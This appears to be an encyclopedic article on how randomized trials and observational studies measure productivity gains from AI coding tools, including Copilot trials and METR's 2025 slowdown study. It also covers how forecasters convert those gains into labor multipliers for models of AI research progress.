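# Measured productivity effects of AI coding tools, and their use as labor inputs in models of AI research

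## What a productivity multiplier means in a model of AI research

AI coding tools use large language models to write, complete or change software for a programmer. Since GitHub put its Copilot assistant on general sale in June 2022, economists, software companies and AI safety researchers have tried to measure the factor by which such tools multiply a programmer's productivity, usually called uplift. Published figures range from a 19% slowdown to self-reported severalfold gains.

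AI companies employ programmers and researchers to build the next generation of AI, so a tool that speeds up programming may speed up AI research too. Economists and forecasters have built mathematical models of that loop. The models include a term for labor, and whoever runs one has to choose a number for how much AI adds to it. Uplift studies are an obvious source for that number, but a typical study reports how long a programmer took to finish a task, while the model requires the number of extra programmers a company would have had to hire to get the same work done without AI.

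### Labor in a research production function

A research production function is a formula that gives research progress from its inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI like this:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the quality of AI algorithms and the dotted A is the speed at which it improves. K is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas, and L is labor. The function F combines K and L into research effort. φ determines whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ accounts for the waste when many people work in parallel, and θ sets the scale.

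Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and AI tools let them do as much work as 150 researchers would without the tools. The labor-equivalent multiplier is 1.5, and L is 150 instead of 100. Progress may rise by less than 50%, because λ may be below one and the laboratory still has the same amount of experiment compute.

Whitfill and Wu had to choose the multiplier themselves. They fitted their function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and set L equal to human labor alone, which amounts to a multiplier of exactly 1. They call that assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. For the future, they consider an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, in which case L is the number of humans plus the number of AI copies that the available computing power can run. The years since 2024 fit neither case well, because people still do much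 of the research but use AI tools that plainly contribute to it.

### Calibration, and why extrapolation magnifies an error

Calibrating a model means choosing parameter values that make it agree with observations. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use calibration to estimate how much research effort rises when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. In their model, a rise of at least 15% per point would let AI progress keep accelerating with no outside growth in staff or computing power. For a rough estimate, they take a fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, assume the uplift was near zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and spread the gain over the 16 ECI points between that model and Claude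 Opus 4.8. The result is 9% per point, since sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four.

The result depends on the survey's fourfold figure. A twofold uplift would give a little over 4% a point, and reaching 15% would take a more than ninefold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and correcting it would move the result further below their threshold. They also warn that uplift studies do not report results in a form that corresponds cleanly to the parameter. This caveat is fairly serious because the fourfold figure describes engineers' tasks, while the parameter describes all research effort, including the part that depends on compute.

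An error in the labor multiplier matters more when a model extrapolates from it than when it describes a single year. If the true multiplier is 1.5 and a modeler uses 2, the model overstates that year's labor by a third. If the multiplier was 1.2 a year earlier and the modeler assumes it keeps growing at the same yearly rate, the projection after four more years is over 15. The same method starting from the correct value of 1.5 gives about 3.7. A feedback loop increases the error further, because the overestimated labor produces better algorithms, which produce more capable AI, which adds more labor.

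The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up AI research before that point. The forecast date rested mainly on the research organization METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one participant wrote that a solid trend in coding uplift would be "significantly better than the METR trend" for extrapolation. That may be true, but establishing a trend requires several measurements of the same quantity, and both the tools and the measurement methods have kept changing.

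### Three generations of tool

Code completion came first. The original Copilot read what a programmer was typing and suggested the next few lines. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, programmers could also ask a chat assistant to explain an error or write a short piece of code, then paste in the answer. By September 2023, Copilot and the code editor Cursor offered chat inside the editor, with direct access to the project's code, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026).

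Agents, which carry out whole tasks, spread from early 2025. A programmer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its work. Demirer and colleagues divide agents by how closely people supervise them. A synchronous agent works while the developer watches and approves its changes. An asynchronous agent works alone on a remote machine and then submits a pull request, a set of changes to be reviewed before joining the main code. The division is blurry because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. *Agentic Much?* (2026) finds that commits (saved bundles of changes) with an agent as author or co-author are larger than those by humans alone.

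A multiplier's meaning depends on the generation of the tool. With code completion, the developer still writes every line and each hour of work yields more, so it is natural to multiply hours by a factor. For agents, Demirer and colleagues instead model useful output as the smaller of the amount the agent produces and the amount people have time to review. Once reviewers are fully occupied, running more agents adds no useful output. AI can count as a separate supply of labor, as the AI copies do in Whitfill and Wu's formula, only when its output needs no review.

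Demirer and colleagues note that most published estimates concern code completion and chat. A modeler who uses an estimate from 2023 is therefore describing a tool that few AI researchers would now choose.

### How the studies estimate an effect

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random who may use the tool, or on which tasks. In a large enough sample, a difference in results then comes from the tool and not from, say, keener programmers having adopted it earlier. But randomization only covers the people and tasks that enter the trial. When METR tried to repeat its earlier trial with newer tools, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and METR (2026) concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound.

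When access to a tool was not assigned by lottery, researchers often use a difference-in-differences study. For example, if developers who adopt a tool go from 10 commits a week to 16, while similar developers who do not adopt it go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 4 commits a week, which is the adopters' gain of 6 minus the 2 they would presumably have gained anyway. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. That assumption fails if developers tend to adopt a tool just as they start a busy project.

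Demirer and colleagues match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the adopter's own year were probably using AI privately. They also check that the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and they run the same analysis on coding tools that contain no AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies similar methods to whole projects, and compares those that already had editor assistants with those that went straight to agents.

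Both kinds of study give an estimate with a margin of error, usually as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three company trials with 4,867 developers and found that access to a code-completion assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors in each direction, runs from about 6% to 46%, so even with thousands of participants the data are consistent with anything from a small effect to a large one. The interval covers only chance variation and doesn't account for the possibility that company programming differs from AI research or that the tool is out of date.

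### Turning percentages into multipliers

Studies report their results in several ways, so a modeler has to convert them to one scale. The simplest starting point is the time ratio, which is the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without it. The inverse of the time ratio is the speed multiplier. A task that takes 18% less time with AI has a time ratio of 0.82 and a speed multiplier of 1/0.82, or about 1.22. The figures below come from the trials that forecasters cite most.

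| Reported result | Time ratio | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks took 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84 (speed) |
| Tasks took 18% less time | 0.82 | 1.22 (speed) |
| Task took 55.8% less time | 0.442 | 2.26 (speed) |
| Developers completed 26% more tasks | not measured | 1.26 (output) |

Unlike the other rows, the last row is based on a count of completed tasks. Developers who complete 26% more tasks may be finishing each one faster, but they may also be working longer hours, choosing smaller tasks or splitting one job into two. The time ratio would be 0.79 if their hours and the size of their tasks had stayed the same, but a count of completed tasks isn't enough to establish that.

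The literature mixes these conventions freely. The 55.8% reduction in time comes from an experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which developers with Copilot wrote a small web server. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) calls it a "55.8% productivity increase", which a reader would naturally enter into a model as 1.56. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports "56 percent faster task completion", which could mean either 1.56 or 2.26. Demirer and colleagues describe METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, as showing a 19% reduction in productivity, which gives 0.81 instead of 0.84. The software blogger Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains of posts that announce an 18% productivity boost from the follow-up trial. His main objection is that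 METR itself considered the data unreliable, but the wording is also wrong, since 18% less time means 22% more speed.

Mistaking a percentage time saving for a percentage gain in speed causes little error when the effect is small. The error grows quickly with the size of the effect, because a time saving cannot exceed 100% while a speed multiplier has no upper limit. An 80% time saving is a speed multiplier of 5, but reading it as an 80% gain in speed gives a multiplier of 1.8.

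Averaging speed multipliers can also mislead. For example, two tasks might each take an hour without AI, while with AI one takes half an hour and the other an hour and a half. The total is two hours either way, so AI saves no time, but the speed multipliers of 2 and 0.67 average 1.33. Adding up the times before converting them to a multiplier avoids this error.

### How many things "productivity" refers to

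Correct arithmetic doesn't settle what a study measured. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found that they used 187 distinct indicators of productivity or of something close to it, such as job satisfaction. A typical paper used five or six.

Time was the most common category, but even the time measurements are rarely comparable. Some papers timed tasks in minutes, some reported percentage changes, and others asked developers to rate on a scale whether they worked faster. One paper may record how long a pull request waits for approval and another how long it waits to be merged, which happens later. Wittig and colleagues conclude that related results can usually be compared only in direction, so one can tell that two studies both found a speedup but not which speedup was larger. They judged it infeasible to pool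 the effect sizes statistically. This makes it hard to calibrate a model, because a production function requires the size of the effect.

The review also suggests that less rigorous measurements produce more positive results. Of the 167 classifiable results, about 63% were positive. The share was 71% for results based on developers' perceptions and 55% for objective ones. It was 81% where a paper only described a tendency and 54% where it ran a statistical test. Many papers contributed several results, so Wittig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Part of the gap may come from question wording. A developer who disagrees with the statement "AI improves my productivity" might mean that AI doesn't change it or that AI reduces it.

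Context also gets little attention. Of the 27 papers that explicitly set out to study productivity, only 15 discussed any outside factor that might have influenced their results, such as a developer's experience or the difficulty of the task. Those 15 papers named 44 such factors in total, 21 of which appear only in METR's 2025 trial.

The same group of workers can have several productivity multipliers, depending on what is measured. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even a perfectly measured speedup can vary with the mix of tasks. In an example from METR (2026), AI halves the time an engineer takes to write code but does not speed up writing documents. The engineer's uplift is 33% on the tasks they did before AI and 50%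 on the tasks they do with it. A gain in code output also translates into a smaller gain in research. METR (2026) calculates that researchers who spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code would get about 2.8 times as much research done if AI helped with nothing else.

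## Randomized experiments with code-completion assistants, 2022–2024

The first randomized trials of AI coding tools tested code-completion assistants, which agents have since overtaken. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, as late as mid-2023 no widely available assistant could open a second file, run a test or read an error message unprompted. The trial results are still cited as estimates of how much AI helps programmers in general. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, which covers data up to June 2026, cites gains of 26–56% for individual developers. Both ends of that range come from trials of GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023.

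### A small web server, written against the clock

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial behind the higher figure. The researchers ran it in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, with 95 professional programmers recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Both groups could search the web. Those who finished had six years of coding experience on average, and most came from India and Pakistan.

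Every participant was asked to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server answers requests for web pages, but this one only had to read a request as text and return the correct response, with no network involved. The researchers supplied a skeleton of the program and twelve tests. They timed each participant from the creation of their copy of the project to the first submission that passed all twelve tests. Faster programmers earned more, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking over two and a half hours.

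The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161, a time saving of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval is 21% to 89%, which corresponds to a speed multiplier of about 1.3 to 9. The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The averages also include only the 35 people in each group who finished. Randomization balances the groups that start a trial, but the people who finish may still differ between groups. If Copilot helped some slower programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, the comparison understates the effect. Other patterns of dropping out could overstate it.

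After the task, both groups estimated on average that Copilot raised productivity by 35%. The control group had only watched a one-minute video about the tool, so the matching estimates may reflect expectations of Copilot more than experience using it.

Peng and colleagues warned that the benefit might vary across tasks and languages. They also speculated about the effect on GDP if a 55.8% productivity gain extended to the 4.6 million Americans in computer and mathematical jobs. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) cited the experiment to support the claim that generative AI "redefines developer productivity". According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the rounded figure, 55%, became the most repeated productivity number in the literature it collected, and every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect.

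### Three companies' ordinary work

Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company had run a Copilot trial to help decide how widely to adopt the tool, and shared its data. Microsoft and Accenture gave a randomly chosen group access months before everyone else, while the manufacturer invited teams in random order over about six weeks. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week. The intervals below were calculated from the published standard errors.

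| Company | Trial period | Developers analyzed | Change in pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,521 | +27.4% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | Jul–Dec 2023 | 316 | +17.9% | −19% to +55% |
| Manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,030 | +54.0% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 | +26.1% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's confidence interval excludes zero. The combined estimate of 26% weights each company by the precision of its own estimate, so it mostly reflects Microsoft's result, which accounts for about 64% of the weight. The manufacturer had twice as many developers but accounts for only about 6%.

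The estimates are imprecise partly because pull requests are infrequent and uneven, and partly because many developers didn't use the tool. Before the trials, the average developer completed 0.86 pull requests a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, or about one every eight weeks. In the first two weeks of the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too. A simple comparison of the two groups is therefore imprecise, because for most of the trial most developers in both groups weren't using Copilot.

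To estimate Copilot's effect on the developers who adopted it, Cui and colleagues used an instrumental-variable estimate, which divides the difference in output between the groups by the difference in adoption. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. The published estimates imply that adoption differed by about 18 percentage points on average over those weeks. Dividing 3.9% by 0.18 gives an estimated increase of about 22% for adopters, assuming that an invitation affects output only by getting people to use the tool. The division also raises the standard error from 3.8 percentage points to 22.

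The headline estimate gives more weight to periods when adoption differed most between the groups, such as March 2023. This is a sensible way to use scarce information, but without the weighting, the combined estimate is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1 points, which is compatible with no effect. The headline estimate also excludes an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after layoffs that hit 42% of the participants. Records of Copilot use in that trial were incomplete, and the estimate for the remaining 204 developers was a 39% fall in pull requests with a standard error of 37 points. Including the trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

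Even if the 26% estimate is right, it applies to developers who adopted Copilot because the company offered it. About 30–40% of developers in each trial never tried it, so the average gain across the whole workforce would have been smaller at the time. Cui and colleagues caution against using those adoption rates to predict later ones, because use of coding assistants spread quickly afterwards.

### A timed task at Google

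For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to do a timed task with or without three AI features in the company's code editor. The experiment ran in June and July 2024. One feature completed code, another adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and the third changed code in response to a written instruction.

The team designed the task to resemble everyday work at Google. Engineers started with ten unfamiliar files totaling 474 lines of code. They had to add a service that recorded a fictional product's messages in Google's storage system, and update the build files and tests. All but three engineers finished the task.

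Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, which gives a speed multiplier of 1.19. The paper's preferred estimate is 21% less time, or a multiplier of 1.27. This estimate uses a regression on the logarithm of time, which reduces the influence of very long sessions and adjusts for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI tools. Its 95% interval runs from 40% less time (a multiplier of 1.67) to 3% more (0.97). The unadjusted difference in log times is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but the adjusted one isn't (p = 0.086), so support for the abstract's claim that AI "significantly shortened" the work depends on the analysis used.

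A modeler interested in total labor hours has some reason to prefer the plain averages, since a company pays for the long sessions too. But 44% of the AI group coded at least five hours a day, against 28% of the control group, and engineers who coded that much were faster on this task in general, so part of the 18-minute difference may not be due to AI. Paradis and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of bias in evaluating their own company's tools.

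### Why 2.26 and 1.26 can both be right

Giving all participants the same task lets researchers measure time exactly and compare the groups on identical work. But researchers have to invent a task that fits into a few hours and has a clear end, which excludes much of what programmers do. Pull requests come from work that a company wanted done, but their number can rise just because the requests get smaller or developers work longer hours. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) adjusted a later Microsoft analysis for coding time because developers may use Copilot more in weeks when they code more.

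Cui and colleagues argue that the scope of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. They found no sign of falling quality at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests. At Accenture, though, the share of successful builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 17%.

Peng and colleagues' speed multiplier of 2.26 and Cui and colleagues' output multiplier of 1.26 differ in what they measure and in the kind of work studied. Google's trial measured speed, as Peng and colleagues did, but in a corporate setting like Cui and colleagues', and its estimate of 1.27 is close to the lower figure. At face value, this suggests that the task and the people explain most of the gap and the outcome measure explains little. Code completion is very well suited to writing a small, standard program from a complete specification, because there is almost no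 existing code to understand. Suggesting the next few lines helps less when engineers have to find their way around unfamiliar files and internal systems, as Google's did. Paradis and colleagues think the main difference was between freelancers of varied skill and full-time Google staff.

But the outcome measure could also explain the entire gap. Suppose developers spend 37 of every 100 working hours on coding that Copilot makes 2.26 times as fast, and the rest of their work still takes 63 hours. The 37 hours shrink to about 16, the whole job takes 79 hours instead of 100, and output per hour rises by 26%. Cui and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that coding is only part of a developer's job. The trials are too imprecise to determine how much each explanation contributes. Chance may also have played a part, since the confidence interval around 2.26 extends down to about 1.27.

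One tool can more than double productivity on one kind of work but raise it much less across a developer's whole job. A model that distinguishes between kinds of research work should therefore give each kind its own multiplier. The trials can't supply these multipliers, because the tools they tested are obsolete and none of the tasks was AI research.

### Who gained most

There is some evidence from these trials that less experienced developers benefit more, but it is weaker than many accounts suggest. Those accounts include the US Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* and *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026).

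At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot raised pull requests by 39% for developers who had been at the company for less than the median time and by 13% for the rest. The estimates were 40% for junior staff and 7% for senior staff. Neither difference is statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.21 and p = 0.13), but both are significant when the comparison covers everyone with access, whether or not they used Copilot. Newer employees were also more likely to adopt the tool and keep using it, so the gain from having access may differ more between groups than the gain from using it.

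Peng and colleagues also found larger gains for programmers with fewer years of experience, at borderline significance (p = 0.063). *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) summarizes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the reported improvement was 52% for beginners, 42% for intermediate programmers and 40% for advanced ones.

In Google's trial, senior engineers were faster overall, and AI seemed to help them slightly more than less senior engineers, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.706). Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI could not yet close a skill gap on a task this complex. If so, beginners may gain more from AI only on simpler work.

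Code completion probably helped a laboratory's most experienced engineers less than it helped others, which is a reason not to apply an average gain to them in a model of AI research. The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers is another reason for caution. Agents could instead help experienced engineers more, because the worker's contribution shifts from writing code to specifying and checking it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* cites a theoretical model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI assistants mainly benefit the least knowledgeable workers, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

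## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

The code-completion trials gave little information about highly experienced programmers working on code they know well. METR studied that group from February to June 2025, when AI coding tools already included supervised agents. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

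### The developers and their projects

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks for open-source projects. The projects included the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a Haskell compiler, and jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The average developer had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

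METR recruited developers through professional contacts, online forums and emails to active contributors, and paid them $150 an hour. It didn't pay a bonus for each finished task, which would have rewarded speed, because Becker and colleagues thought it might also lead developers to split up their work or lower their standards. They excluded three other developers, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating.

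### From a to-do list to a timed task

Each developer began by listing real work they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. METR asked for at least ten tasks, ideally of two hours or less, so developers broke up larger jobs. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. They also rated how familiar they were with that type of work and how much they would need to look up.

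After the developers had listed their tasks, METR flipped a simulated coin for each one to decide whether they could use AI. (It assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method, and leaving them out gives a slowdown of 20%.) When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Otherwise they could not use generative AI, including code completion, but could still use search engines. Because the tasks were listed first, AI could not inflate the result by leading developers to split one job into several, as it could in trials that counted pull requests.

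Most developers used the code editor Cursor, usually with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for subscriptions and gave each developer a short training session, in which they had to get Cursor's agent to edit a file in their own project and then undo the change. Goedecke, a software engineer who often complains about AI studies, praised this one for testing state-of-the-art tools on real work.

Developers did their tasks in any order and submitted each one to the project as a pull request, which another contributor usually reviewed. They reported how long they actively worked before the review and how long they spent afterwards on requested changes, not counting time waiting for a reviewer. They also recorded their screens, which let METR check the reported times and whether people had followed the rules. For 27 tasks that had not gone through review when the study ended, Becker and colleagues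 used the average post-review time.

### How the forecasts sharpen the estimate

The tasks ranged from minutes to hours of work, and with only 246 of them a series of coin flips can easily give one side the harder ones. That happened to a small extent. Developers had forecast that the AI-allowed tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. To correct for such differences, Becker and colleagues fitted this regression:

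$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

T is the time task i took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and T with a hat is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. δ measures how strongly actual times rise with forecast times, α is a constant, and ε is everything the forecast misses. β is the effect of AI on the logarithm of time, so the time ratio is e^β, which was 1.19.

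Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment cannot have influenced them, and controlling for them does not bias the estimate. The forecasts only need to correlate with the actual times, even if they are inaccurate, and the correlation was about 0.6. If the correlation is similar for the logarithms of the times, the forecasts account for over a third of the variation in task times. Controlling for them then narrows the confidence interval by about a fifth, as much as running 50% more tasks would.

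Actual times still varied a lot from the forecasts. The maintainer of jsdom, who took part in the trial, expected one AI-allowed task to take 30 minutes and spent over four hours on it. He also forecast 20 minutes for a bug fix without AI and finished it in 6. He wondered at first whether METR had been unlucky with his tasks, but forecasts were wrong in both directions and in both conditions, and such errors tend to average out over many tasks.

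AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, before any regression adjustment. Most of the gap between that figure and the regression estimate of 19% arises because the AI-allowed tasks were harder. They were forecast to take about 1.09 times as long as the other tasks, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 to adjust for this gives about 1.22.

### Expected, remembered and measured effects

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts first read a detailed description of the trial, and they earned more for accurate predictions. The table shows all the figures on the same scales.

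| | Change in time | Time ratio | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 1.19 | 0.84 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, or a speed multiplier between 0.98 and 0.72, so it only just excludes no effect. The evidence against a large time saving is much stronger. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from no effect but about 5 from the 20% saving the developers believed AI had given them. A reader could reasonably doubt that AI slowed these developers down at all and still accept that they greatly overestimated how much it helped, which is a reason to discount surveys that ask engineers about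 their own speedup.

The developers greatly overestimated how much time AI would save overall, but they seem to have had a fair sense of which tasks it would help with most. The more time they expected AI to save on a task, the smaller the slowdown was, and there was no slowdown on tasks where they expected savings of a third or more.

At the end of the study, the developers estimated AI's effect on their speed by answering a single survey question about all their tasks together. To answer it, they had to compare the work they did with an imagined version of the same work without AI. The jsdom maintainer found repetitive jobs more engaging with an agent, because trying to get it to do everything with minimal help was like a game, but he didn't think the agent made them faster. When he later reread his notes on each task, he was struck by how much time he had lost to the agent's missteps.

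### Where the time went

To find out how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues at METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of all the hours worked, in segments of about ten seconds. After dropping recordings with rule-breaking, broken video or a large mismatch with the reported time, they had 84 hours from 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI allowed.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%, which together come to about 15 minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Combined with prompting and idle time, this exceeded the time saved on coding and searching.

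Some of the idle time may have been spent waiting for the AI, since one developer mentioned using Twitter while it generated code. The percentages are also only a rough guide to the whole trial, because the labelers started with the shorter recordings and many developers did not record small changes they made after a review.

### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, so their verdicts are suggestive at best. Their first version covered 20 causes, and they later added the possibility that heavy users of AI had declined to take part.

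Overoptimism is the first of the five supported causes. Nobody had to use AI, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. They presumably continued because they thought it was saving them time. This makes 0.84 a strange multiplier to use in a model of AI research. A laboratory that knew its tools slowed its developers down could return to a multiplier of 1 by not using them, so a multiplier below 1 partly measures people's mistakes about when to use a tool.

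The developers' familiarity with the code also seems to have mattered. AI slowed them more on types of task they knew well and on tasks for which they didn't need to look anything up. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares changes, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Developers rated their tasks on these points only in the second half of the trial, and Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate.

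The other three supported causes concern the AI's difficulty with these projects. Developers said it did worse in large and complex code, and one complained it introduced as many errors as it fixed. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code before using it. Finally, it lacked the undocumented knowledge that long-standing contributors have, such as which odd-looking line must stay so that old data still works.

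The jsdom maintainer's experience fits this description. He was surprised that the agent didn't pick up simple conventions from the many example tests in neighboring folders. When he asked for new features based on web standards, the models tended to follow older versions of the standards, and one kept adding a constant that is not in the current standard. These mistakes would matter little in a throwaway program, but in a million lines of shared code they meant he had to check every attempt and rewrite his instructions.

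Several less interesting explanations did not hold up:

- An unfamiliar editor could have slowed people down, but developers who used comparable editors with and without AI were slowed by 24%.
- Few people broke the rules. METR found AI use in 3 of 54 labeled recordings of tasks where AI was off limits. In the other condition, developers used no AI in 16% of recordings. Both kinds of departure probably pull the measured effect slightly toward zero.
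- Developers left 13 assigned tasks unfinished, and those who finished everything were slowed by 21%.
- Errors in reported times can't account for the result, because the lengths of the screen recordings gave a 25% slowdown where the developers' own reports on the same tasks gave 24%. Extreme assumptions about the missing review times gave 14% and 23%.
- Other statistical methods gave similar results.
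- The models were at or near the frontier when developers used them.

Some of the unclear cases would change what the 19% means. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of forecast work, though this could be chance (p = 0.16). If they were adding useful tests or features, productivity fell by less than the time ratio implies. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the rest, and the extra lines may just reflect wordier code. Changes after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests.

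Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain this. Some developers may also have used AI more than usual because they were in a study about AI. Those who said they were experimenting or using as much AI as possible had a larger estimated slowdown than those who used it normally, but the difference was not clear enough to show whether overuse contributed to the slowdown.

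It is also unclear how much the choice of tasks affected the result. The tasks were smaller than these developers' usual work and excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Small, well-defined tasks suit AI, but also experts who can finish them from memory. Waiting for the AI took too little time to explain much of the slowdown by itself. Cursor typically generated only a few thousand tokens (pieces of text) per request. Generating many solutions and picking the best might have worked better, but earlier trials with positive results didn't do that either.

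### Objections to the trial

The trial had only 16 developers, and five of them supplied 112 of the 246 tasks. The published confidence interval treats tasks as the unit of analysis. Becker and colleagues defend this by saying that they assigned AI by task and did not choose the developers at random. Allowing for similarities between tasks by the same developer gave similar intervals, but repeatedly resampling developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider one. That matters because the lower end of the main interval is only 2%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so no single person drove the result. But the trial is much better evidence about these 16 people than about experienced developers in general.

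*On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a commentary that collected reactions to the trial, says that by far the strongest counterargument is the participants' lack of experience with this kind of AI. Nearly all of them had used chatbots like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found that developers who already knew Cursor were slowed down about as much as the others. Leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use.

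There is almost no evidence about developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. The only one known at publication took roughly 25% less time with AI. A second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including him moves the estimated effect for this group to about zero. The checks make it unlikely that a few more days of practice would have removed the slowdown, but they don't rule out a benefit from months of practice.

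The participant with the best result, Quentin Anthony, had a 38% speedup and attributed the difference largely to how people use the tools. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) describes how he chooses different models for different jobs and controls exactly what information each one receives. He may well be right about his own work, but the average developer contributed only about 15 tasks, so individual estimates are very noisy, and the highest of the 16 will usually be too high. The jsdom maintainer, who had little experience with agents before the trial, thought agent mode was easy to learn and doubted that inexperience was a major reason for the slowdown, though he thought people who invested in customizing their tools could get more out of them.

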